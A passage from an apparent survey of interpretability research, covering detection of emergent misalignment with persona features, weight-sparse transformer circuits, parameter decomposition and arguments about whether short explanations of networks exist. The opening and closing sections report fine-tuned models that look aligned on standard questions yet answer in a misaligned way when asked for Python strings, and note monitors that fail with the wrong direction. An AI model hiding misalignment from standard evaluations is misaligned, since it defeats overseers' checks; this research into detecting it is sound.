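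A developer who only wants to catch a bad fine-tuning run may not need any of these answers. It could be enough to notice that the toxic persona feature has become more active, and then discard the model. Wang and colleagues found that the change in this feature separated all their misaligned models from the aligned ones. They also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment appeared in their tests when 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was wrong, but the feature was already noticeably more active with 5% bad data.

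Work by Dubiński and colleagues may explain why. Their models trained on data containing 5% insecure code seemed aligned on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to write them as Python strings. The feature may have detected a disposition that the standard questions didn't trigger. This is a guess, since the two studies mixed the insecure code with different data, but researchers could test it by adding coding cues to the questions.

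Developers can also screen the training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that persona vectors can identify the examples that will cause a trait, and gets more accurate results by combining these vectors with estimates of each example's effect on training. Li and colleagues' method also works before fine-tuning. Neither method requires an explanation of how later layers use the direction.

But a monitor needs the right direction, and the one for insecure code was wrong for the model trained on medical advice. Wang and colleagues also had an easier problem than most developers will have, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was common, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They showed that part of the search works without that knowledge. When they measured features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among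 the 100 that rose most. But they still needed known examples of misbehaviour to check which features mattered.

The conditions matter more when a developer is checking whether a repair worked. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment score to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of ordinary chat, and misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. With the Python format, the rate was still about ten times higher, though only 0.41%. A developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to try that format.

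## Closing quotation marks: sparse training and splitting up the weights

Most of the descriptions so far are of networks that were not trained to be easy to describe. Researchers can also make description easier by changing the network or the parts they divide it into. OpenAI trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so researchers have only a few connections to explain for each neuron. Another group, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, splits the weights of an ordinary network into pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input.

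### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights they kept, reaching about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design.

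A weight of zero is equivalent to a missing connection. Every MLP neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from every channel (entry) of the residual stream, but a neuron in a sparse transformer can read from only a few. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many channels.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They gave an on-off switch to every node, meaning a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An optimiser adjusted the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. They fixed each switched-off node at its average activation over ordinary Python code. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

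### Nine connections that close a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the type of quotation mark that opened it. After `print("hello` it should continue with `")`, and after `print('hello` with `')`. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another neuron is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
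2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to decide where to attend. The last token always asks for the same thing, so the head attends to the token where the detector is active.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the last position, where its sign determines which closing mark gets the higher logit.

If the attention score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for nine other tokens, the head gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of its attention. If the type neuron is 1 for double quotes and −1 for single quotes, the head outputs about 0.94 for double quotes and −0.94 for single quotes.

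The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, where an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. It does the task almost perfectly when every other node is held at its average value, and removing circuits like this one from the intact models severely harms performance. The two neurons and two attention channels at its core have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the circuit's nine, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that somebody could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

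They are confident of this mechanism only for the prompts in their task, and some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code. The constant query is also a simplification, since imposing it across all the training text raised the loss by 18% of the amount that removing the head's output did. If the code contains an earlier string with the other type of quotation mark, and both opening marks activate the detector equally, their contributions should cancel. The nine edges alone don't explain how the model would then pick the right closing mark.

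### Using a circuit to find failures

A second circuit, which passed a harder test, decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

This description implies two weaknesses. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should misclassify a long nested list as flat. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier code comment should make it misclassify a flat list as nested. Gao and colleagues found both failures in the full, unpruned model. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also misclassified long lists. The description could therefore be used to choose new inputs and predict the wrong answers, and the published algorithm for choosing "Mary"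 worked much less well for this.

To get the short version of this circuit, the team manually removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. This version's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. The team thinks this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

### What the smaller circuits cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparsely trained model with an ordinarily trained one that predicted Python code equally well, pruning both for every task. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

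Part of this advantage comes from how circuit size is measured. Pruning removes nodes, and the size is the number of nonzero weights between the nodes that remain. If ten neurons read from the same ten channels, an ordinary network has 100 edges between them, even if most have hardly any effect, while a sparse network might have a dozen. The measure is still reasonable, because somebody explaining the ordinary circuit would have to show that the small weights don't matter.

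The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. At a fixed network size, sparser weights also make the model less capable. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its ability and its circuits, but the team has not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

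Some of the complexity has also moved into the pattern of connections. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording which weights are nonzero takes about 11 bits for each one, in addition to the bits for its value. A wider network has more possible patterns, which may be one reason it performs better.

The circuits are short, but each covers one narrow choice. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and explained them by hand, spending about a day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead tries to explain the whole network, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But a list with one explanation per weight is at least as long as the list of weights, unless many explanations follow a common pattern.

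### Bridges to ordinary models

Most useful models are not sparse, so Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing, ordinary four-layer model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded accurate translation, and it also rewarded matching the ordinary model's output when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

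They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the ordinary model. On a prompt with a double quotation mark, they changed the quotation-type channel to its value for a single quotation mark. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They also changed a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as `while`, which should end in a colon. This made the ordinary model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

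These results show that the bridges can find directions that influence the ordinary model, but not that that model computes the answer with the same nine connections. A description of the ordinary model would also have to include the bridges, which are large tables of weights. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, to save computation.

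### Splitting a weight matrix

*Parameter decomposition* leaves the network as it is and writes its weights as a sum of pieces. The example of three colours stored in two dimensions shows how this works. Its weight matrix has one column per colour:

W = rows (1, −1/2, −1/2) and (0, √3/2, −√3/2)

We can split W into three matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. For pure red, the red piece alone gives 1, 0 and 0, the same final output as the full matrix. Adding half of the green piece changes the green readout to −1/4, which becomes zero because it is negative. Any amount of the green and blue pieces, from none to all, leaves the final output unchanged, but removing the red piece destroys it. A mixture of red and green needs both of those pieces but not the blue one.

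The three pieces together contain the same six numbers as W, so the full list is no shorter, but a reader needs only two of the numbers for a pure colour. This helps only if the reader knows when each piece matters, which here is simply when its colour is present.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three objectives for finding such pieces automatically:

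- **Faithfulness.** The pieces add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality.** Each input needs as few pieces as possible to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity.** Each piece involves as few layers and independent directions as possible.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each piece of the weights influences the output. It keeps only the most influential pieces and trains them to reproduce the output on their own.

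They tested it on toy networks whose correct decomposition they already knew. For the network that stores five features in two dimensions, the pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions (a cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11% too small. In a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, the method found a piece for each function, though some pieces also contained part of another function. The method was sensitive to its settings, and every piece took as much memory as the entire network.

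### Testing pieces by partly removing them

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to a single weight matrix and consists of two vectors. It measures how much of the first vector is present in the input and outputs the second vector scaled by that amount.

They also replaced the gradient estimates with a trained function that predicts each piece's importance, *g*, on a given input. During training, they multiply each piece by

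m = g + (1 − g) r

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the piece stays intact. If *g* is 0, the piece can be anywhere between absent and fully present. The network has to give the same output in every case, while a penalty pushes all the importance values towards zero.

Without the random multipliers, a lookup table could pass the test. Somebody could invent a piece for each training input that reproduces the right output, and declare all the other pieces unimportant for that input. Each input would need only one piece, but the list would be as long as the training data and wouldn't explain anything about the network. The random multipliers prevent this because they would leave the other pieces partly present, which would spoil the output. The method found the known mechanisms in all of the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

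### A whole language model in 10,000 pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. This version uses multipliers chosen to do as much damage as possible, as well as random ones. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 important at each token position.

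Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. One is active on the word "it", and another on punctuation and spaces. The pieces also span multiple attention heads. Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and a single pair of pieces accounts for much of this behaviour in all of them. In this case, a description in terms of pieces is shorter than a list of heads.

The complete list may not be shorter than the network. Judging by the model's dimensions, each piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 pieces take between 15 and 38 million. The matrices they replace contain about 28 million. As with the three colours, the saving is in how much is needed for each input. For a single token position, 205 pieces take between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the matrices.

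The number of pieces, at least, doesn't seem arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). By contrast, the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available.

Accuracy falls when only the important pieces remain. The loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, which is no better than the original model's loss after 12% of its training.

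The conditions under which a piece matters are also far more complicated than "when its colour is present". Another transformer predicts which pieces matter by reading the original model's activations from every layer. A person with only the list of pieces can't work out which 205 apply to a new sentence. Short labels help, but the automatic ones missed some of the pieces' roles. The texts that the pieces respond to are about as coherent as those for transcoder features.

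The pieces also interact through the network's neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how. They acknowledge that a short list of important pieces is a proxy for their actual goal, a short description of the computation.

They did manage to edit the model by hand. Some pieces are active at the start of emoticons such as `:)`, and rewriting one piece's output vector made the model finish emoticons with "o", as in `:o`. They picked this example because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

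### Fourteen pieces or 158

The size of a circuit depends heavily on how strictly researchers test it. After `< u , v`, this model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 55%. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that predict the bracket correctly when all the others are absent, but the prediction fails completely when they add back the worst combination of the others. A circuit trained to withstand such combinations needed 158 pieces.

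They got a similar result for "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" 59% of the time. Six pieces alone raised this to 90%, but adding the worst combination of other pieces lowered it to less than 0.05%. The stricter circuit had 150 pieces and still gave "her" 44% in the worst case. The six pieces include the parts that favour "her", but not the parts that suppress competing answers.

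The quotation-mark circuit may have the same gap. Its nine edges passed a test that fixes every other node at its average value. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much harder to get circuits to work when the other nodes took real values from unrelated code. They regard averages as an acceptable compromise, but a circuit that passes only with averages doesn't explain why the rest of the network normally doesn't disrupt the circuit.

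Combining circuits makes the description longer again. For "The prince lost", the stricter circuit has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess circuit, so describing both prompts takes 215 pieces. The total should grow more slowly as prompts share more pieces, but nobody has combined enough circuits to show where it levels off.

The strictest possible test may also be the wrong one, because a search for the worst combination can exploit tiny random effects in parts of the network that almost never matter, and a description that has to include them all will be very long. Bushnaq and colleagues would rather leave these effects out and accept rare failures. But it isn't yet clear from their decomposition how much to leave out. Its outputs stay fairly close to the original model's after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, and bear almost no relation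 to them after 160.

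## General arguments about whether short descriptions exist

A search can miss a short description that exists, and finding one shows only that the network searched has one. Some researchers have therefore looked for general arguments about whether to expect short descriptions. Most of the arguments they have found are against expecting them, but these arguments rule out less than they seem to.

### Counting descriptions

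A yes-or-no function on three bits has eight possible inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose every description is a string of zeros and ones. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 strings with fewer than six bits (including the empty one), and each can describe at most one function. At least 193 of the 256 functions therefore need six bits or more, while a complete lookup table takes only eight bits.

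A function with 20 input bits and one output bit has a table of 1,048,576 entries, and fewer than one such function in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its table. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses this counting argument to study explanations of AI systems. (This is not the Rao of the emergent misalignment study.) The paper measures length by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the function. Changing the programming language makes little difference for large functions, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length.

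Allowing some errors doesn't help much if the function is random. Rao states that for nearly every random yes-or-no function, any simpler explanation is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The stated range includes explanations almost as long as the function's table of outputs. That can't be right, because storing 60% of the table and guessing the rest gives errors on only about 20% of the inputs. But the proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or nearly 190,000 bits for a function with 20-bit inputs.

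People train networks on tasks that have some regularity, so trained networks are not random functions. A random table of answers to the 12,769 sums modulo 113 would take about 87,000 bits to write down, but the rule for adding modulo 113 fits on one line. We therefore can't infer from a count of all possible functions how many trained networks have short descriptions.

Kolmogorov complexity is also an odd measure of understanding, because a short program can describe a network by retraining it. A few pages of code could generate Othello-GPT's 20 million random games, repeat the training from the same random start and reproduce all 25 million weights, if the hardware gives identical results each time. This program describes the network completely, but it doesn't help anyone understand how the network flips discs. It isn't a compact description either, since nobody can follow it without running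 the network. A network with no short program has no compact description, but many of the small networks that researchers study do have short programs that merely repeat the training.

### Complex tasks and complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, have an argument that doesn't treat networks as random. It concerns *completely faithful* explanations, from which a fixed program can calculate the model's output probabilities to any precision. Leaving out some small terms, they prove that

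−log₂ Q(y|x) + |e| ≥ C(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Q(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y. The explanation e is |e| bits long, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

The proof relies on data compression. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and then use a code that gives likely answers short codewords, of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the codeword are enough to reproduce y, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. Suppose the right answer to a prompt needs a program of 10,000 bits, and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. The explanation must then have at least 8,000 bits, or roughly 1,100 characters of plain text. A better model would give the right answer a higher probability, which would raise this minimum. The same inequality holds on average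 over all prompts.

Suzuki and Wang point out that if a long explanation has a regular pattern, a short explanation also exists, because a short program could generate the long one.

However, the inequality forces an explanation to be long only if the answers are both complex and predictable. Reproducing 1,000 coin flips takes about 1,000 bits, but a model that gives heads and tails equal chances has a one-line explanation, because the first term accounts for all the unpredictability. Much of the complexity of ordinary text may also be unpredictable. Suzuki and Wang think nobody can calculate C(y|x) for realistic tasks, and they only hypothesize that no short program could write text well.

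The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that are nearly right. Even the Clock formula for modular addition isn't completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on partly faithful explanations to future work.

### How often must a simple explanation be wrong?

Rao proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, its program would also be a program for the model, so the model couldn't be more complex than the explanation.

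The theorem guarantees only one error. For a function on 20 bits, that could be one input in a million, and the theorem can't be used to identify it. Rao extends the claim to the average error over the inputs a model receives, but the extension fails if some inputs never occur. For example, "It adds the numbers and compares the sum with 4" is a simpler description of the invented network that judges sums with three heuristics. The description is sometimes wrong about numbers above 3, but its average error is zero if nobody enters such numbers.

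An explanation's usefulness depends as much on which inputs it gets wrong as on how many. In the study of brackets, a rule could match a network on every familiar sequence and fail on nearly all unfamiliar ones. An explanation that fails on a few harmless inputs is much more useful than one that fails equally often but only when the model is about to do something dangerous.

A second result concerns smooth functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. One can describe such a function by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and listing one output for each. If every input is between 0 and 1, the multiple is 1, and errors of up to 0.1 are acceptable, this method takes 64 boxes for two inputs and about a trillion for ten.

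The number of boxes measures the length of this kind of description, but a particular function may have a much shorter description of another kind. For example, the average of ten numbers is a smooth function that can be described in a few words. Rao also gives a minimum error for explanations of any smooth function, but this minimum can't apply to every smooth function, because a function that always returns 0 is smooth and has an exact one-line description.

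### Simple training, complicated results

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that the compact part of a neural network is the procedure that trains it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its knowledge is in millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

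They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, although it has 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, and they expect any short list to leave out rules that would still improve play a lot. They think most human knowledge is similar. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them.

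They also reject a common analogy with physics. A few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and keep traces of their past only briefly. But each neuron in a brain may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

The argument is convincing for everything a network knows, but less convincing for a single behaviour. A network can store a long list of arbitrary facts and use them in a simple way. For example, the description "Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer unless the name is familiar" is short because it leaves out the list of familiar names. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that simple models work in simple domains, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves, and that approximate descriptions can be useful.

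One demanding test proposed for a good description is whether it lets people write a powerful network directly, without training. ARC did this for its small networks, but its hand-built network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers didn't explain the trained one. So passing the test shows that somebody understands the task, but may show little about a particular network.

Simon and colleagues also focus on training but are more optimistic about the analogy with physics. They expect a mathematical theory of how networks learn, based on simplified cases, limits such as infinite width, and laws for aggregate quantities such as test performance. They don't expect it to describe everything, since a fully detailed description would be as large as what it describes. Such a theory could succeed completely and still not predict which sums a model will get wrong.

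### Terabytes and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar case against short mechanistic accounts in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. If this were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

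A large file size is weak evidence that a network has no short description, because training often produces a network much larger than its task requires. One line of code could replace the modular addition network. A short description would show that such a model is larger than necessary, but that is no reason to think the description impossible. People's failure to write rules unaided also doesn't mean that none exist, since researchers found the Pizza algorithm by studying a trained network. But these examples come from small networks trained on exact tasks, and nobody has found anything comparable for recognising pedestrians.

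Their point about exceptions is harder to answer. A summary keeps the main patterns and drops unusual cases, which are often where a model is dangerous. The catalogue of arithmetic heuristics has this weakness.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding the components for one task, and those components worked less well when the format changed slightly. In another study, a neuron seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a different set of texts. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". This now seems too harsh, because later in 2025 Gao and colleagues used a short account of how a sparse network counts brackets to predict its failures.

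They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to detect and change a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that looking for mechanisms doesn't require starting with neurons, because mechanisms can exist at any level, and biologists study them in cells, organs and whole animals. Working at a higher level still leaves the problem of exceptions. The directions associated with broad misbehaviour are high-level patterns, but the one for insecure code was useless for models trained on bad medical advice.

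### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if a network contains a small circuit, finding it may take too long. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets of neurons, so nobody can try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies whether a cleverer search could find a circuit without trying every subset. In a typical version of the problem, the search receives an MLP, an input and a size limit, and has to find a circuit within the limit that gives the same output as the full network on that input.

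Many versions of the problem are provably NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow. Keeping the network shallow doesn't generally make the problem easy. For many of the hard versions, no efficient method can guarantee an approximate solution either.

These results are about the worst case, which includes networks that nobody would train. Adolfi and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that researchers know too little about typical networks to assume anything more favourable, and that existing search methods often disagree or find circuits that aren't faithful. Still, a short description can exist even if it is hard to find. In practice, researchers use methods that find good circuits but don't guarantee the smallest, so the size of a published circuit is usually an upper limit on the size of the smallest one.

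An easier target is a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron that it needs, though others may be unnecessary. For a single input, a simple search can find one, provided that the circuit fails with none of the neurons and works with all of them. The search puts the neurons in any order and tests the first half. If that works, it tests the first quarter, and if not, it tests the first three quarters. It continues narrowing the range in this way until it finds a point where adding one neuron turns failure into success, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The neurons up to and including that one form a quasi-minimal circuit. This circuit may be much larger than the smallest one, and it may fail on other inputs. Even checking one circuit on every possible input can be hard.

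### Two correct explanations that disagree

A behaviour can also have more than one circuit. Consider a network that receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(a − b)

h₄ = ReLU(b − a)

The network outputs yes if h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is above 0.5. The first two neurons count the ones and cancel the count if there are two. The last two measure the difference between the inputs. If we set either pair to zero, the other still gets all four cases right. Each pair is a perfectly faithful circuit with its own algorithm, and no test on these four inputs can show which is "the" explanation.

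The difference shows on inputs outside the original set:

| a and b | Counting pair alone | Difference pair alone | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, yes | 1, yes | 2, yes |
| 1 and 1 | 0, no | 0, no | 0, no |
| 2 and 0 | 0, no | 2, yes | 2, yes |
| 2 and 1 | −1, no | 1, yes | 0, no |

Each circuit is right about one of the last two cases and wrong about the other. The complete description needs both.

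According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that, in general, one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This problem remains whether researchers start from the circuit or from a proposed algorithm.

Williams and colleagues don't regard multiple explanations as a failure, because different ones can serve different purposes. That reasoning works when the explanations describe different levels of the same process. It doesn't work for the network above, where the two circuits make conflicting predictions and each is sometimes wrong.

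### Casper's second challenge

In February 2023, the researcher Stephen Casper published two interpretability challenges. In the second, people had to work out the secret rule behind the labels in a transformer's training data. The network receives two numbers *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, and outputs true or false. The rule takes about ten lines of code and combines three curved or straight boundaries with a term that depends only on *x*, the remainder when x^1.5, rounded down, is divided by 8. For *x* from 64 to 68, this remainder is 0, 4, 0, 4 and 0, so the labels can differ considerably between neighbouring values of *x*.

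Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn submitted a solution without any pseudocode (an informal program) for the rule. They argued that finding it was intractable, because the network seemed to label each point by interpolating from nearby ones. Casper accepted this and marked the challenge as solved, with an asterisk.

A later reply, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, proposes that the network does have a coherent algorithm. Every row of the correct table is either constant or switches between true and false at one or two values of *y*. Listing the pattern and any crossover points for each of the 113 rows would take at most about 1,800 bits, which is a seventh of the full table but still more than a few lines of text. The network seems to build these patterns from simple parts, such as "make the right side of this row false". The summed effects of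 four of its 1,024 MLP neurons give the same answer as the full network in 98.7% of cases.

This improves on "it interpolates", but it isn't pseudocode for the network. The author picked the four neurons deliberately, and their output differs from the full network's on about 170 of the 12,769 pairs. They do badly on rows with two changes, where the full network also makes most of its mistakes. The crossover points come from jagged curves that the author could only partly explain. The author later suggested that both accounts could be right, with an algorithm for the row patterns and interpolation for the crossovers.

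Casper found the new account compelling and remarked on how much the two accounts of the same network differed. The first team had reasonable grounds to stop looking, yet somebody else found more structure within months, so the challenge is only weak evidence that no short description exists. It also shows how hard such a disagreement is to settle, even when everyone knows the rule behind the labels.

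### Comparing explanations without stating them

Sun and Toneva propose a way to tell whether two networks work the same way without first knowing how either one works. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. Then they test whether a network's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. The two networks score 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer about half the time, which means the comparison can't tell them apart.

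They first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with the counting networks.

Models compared on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" scored 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two. Earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, so researchers might be able to study the smallest and apply what they learn to the largest.

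The method needs a circuit to start from, because the circuit identifies which components can safely be changed. The method can't show that a short description exists, because two networks could share a procedure that nobody can state briefly. But it could reduce the number of networks that need separate explanations.

### What the descriptions are for

How much these arguments matter depends on what researchers want to do with a description. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, two of which differ sharply in this respect. *Pragmatic* interpretability aims at practical safety measures and tests them on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real problem. *Ambitious* interpretability aims at a complete understanding of the mechanism. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues set out a pragmatic programme, and Gao, whose team trained the sparse transformers,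 argued for full understanding.

The pragmatic side judges a method by whether it does better on a useful task than a simpler method. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that researchers at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, which included doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. For pragmatists, such results are a good reason to change methods, even if the autoencoders' features describe the model correctly. By the same standard, a probe is a success if it reliably detects a hidden behaviour.

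Neither result would settle much for someone who wants full understanding. They would judge an account by whether it includes everything that matters, survives strict ablations and predicts what the network will do on new inputs. The bracket-counting circuit in a sparse transformer did well on prediction. This standard may make failure hard to recognise, because one can always explain a disappointing result by saying that the understanding is not yet complete.

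Work from 2026 offers some support to each side. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application, which favours the pragmatic approach. But their theorem doesn't rule out long, complete explanations, and ARC, for example, seeks explanations about as long as the network itself. Barez and colleagues say that the approaches have different trade-offs, and that it is an open problem to determine when safety requires any mechanistic understanding.

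The models trained partly on insecure code seemed aligned on the standard questions, which are used as a proxy for broad misbehaviour, but not when the prompt asked for a Python string. A complete account of the mechanism should have revealed this condition in advance, but nobody has one. The researchers found the problem by trying different prompts.
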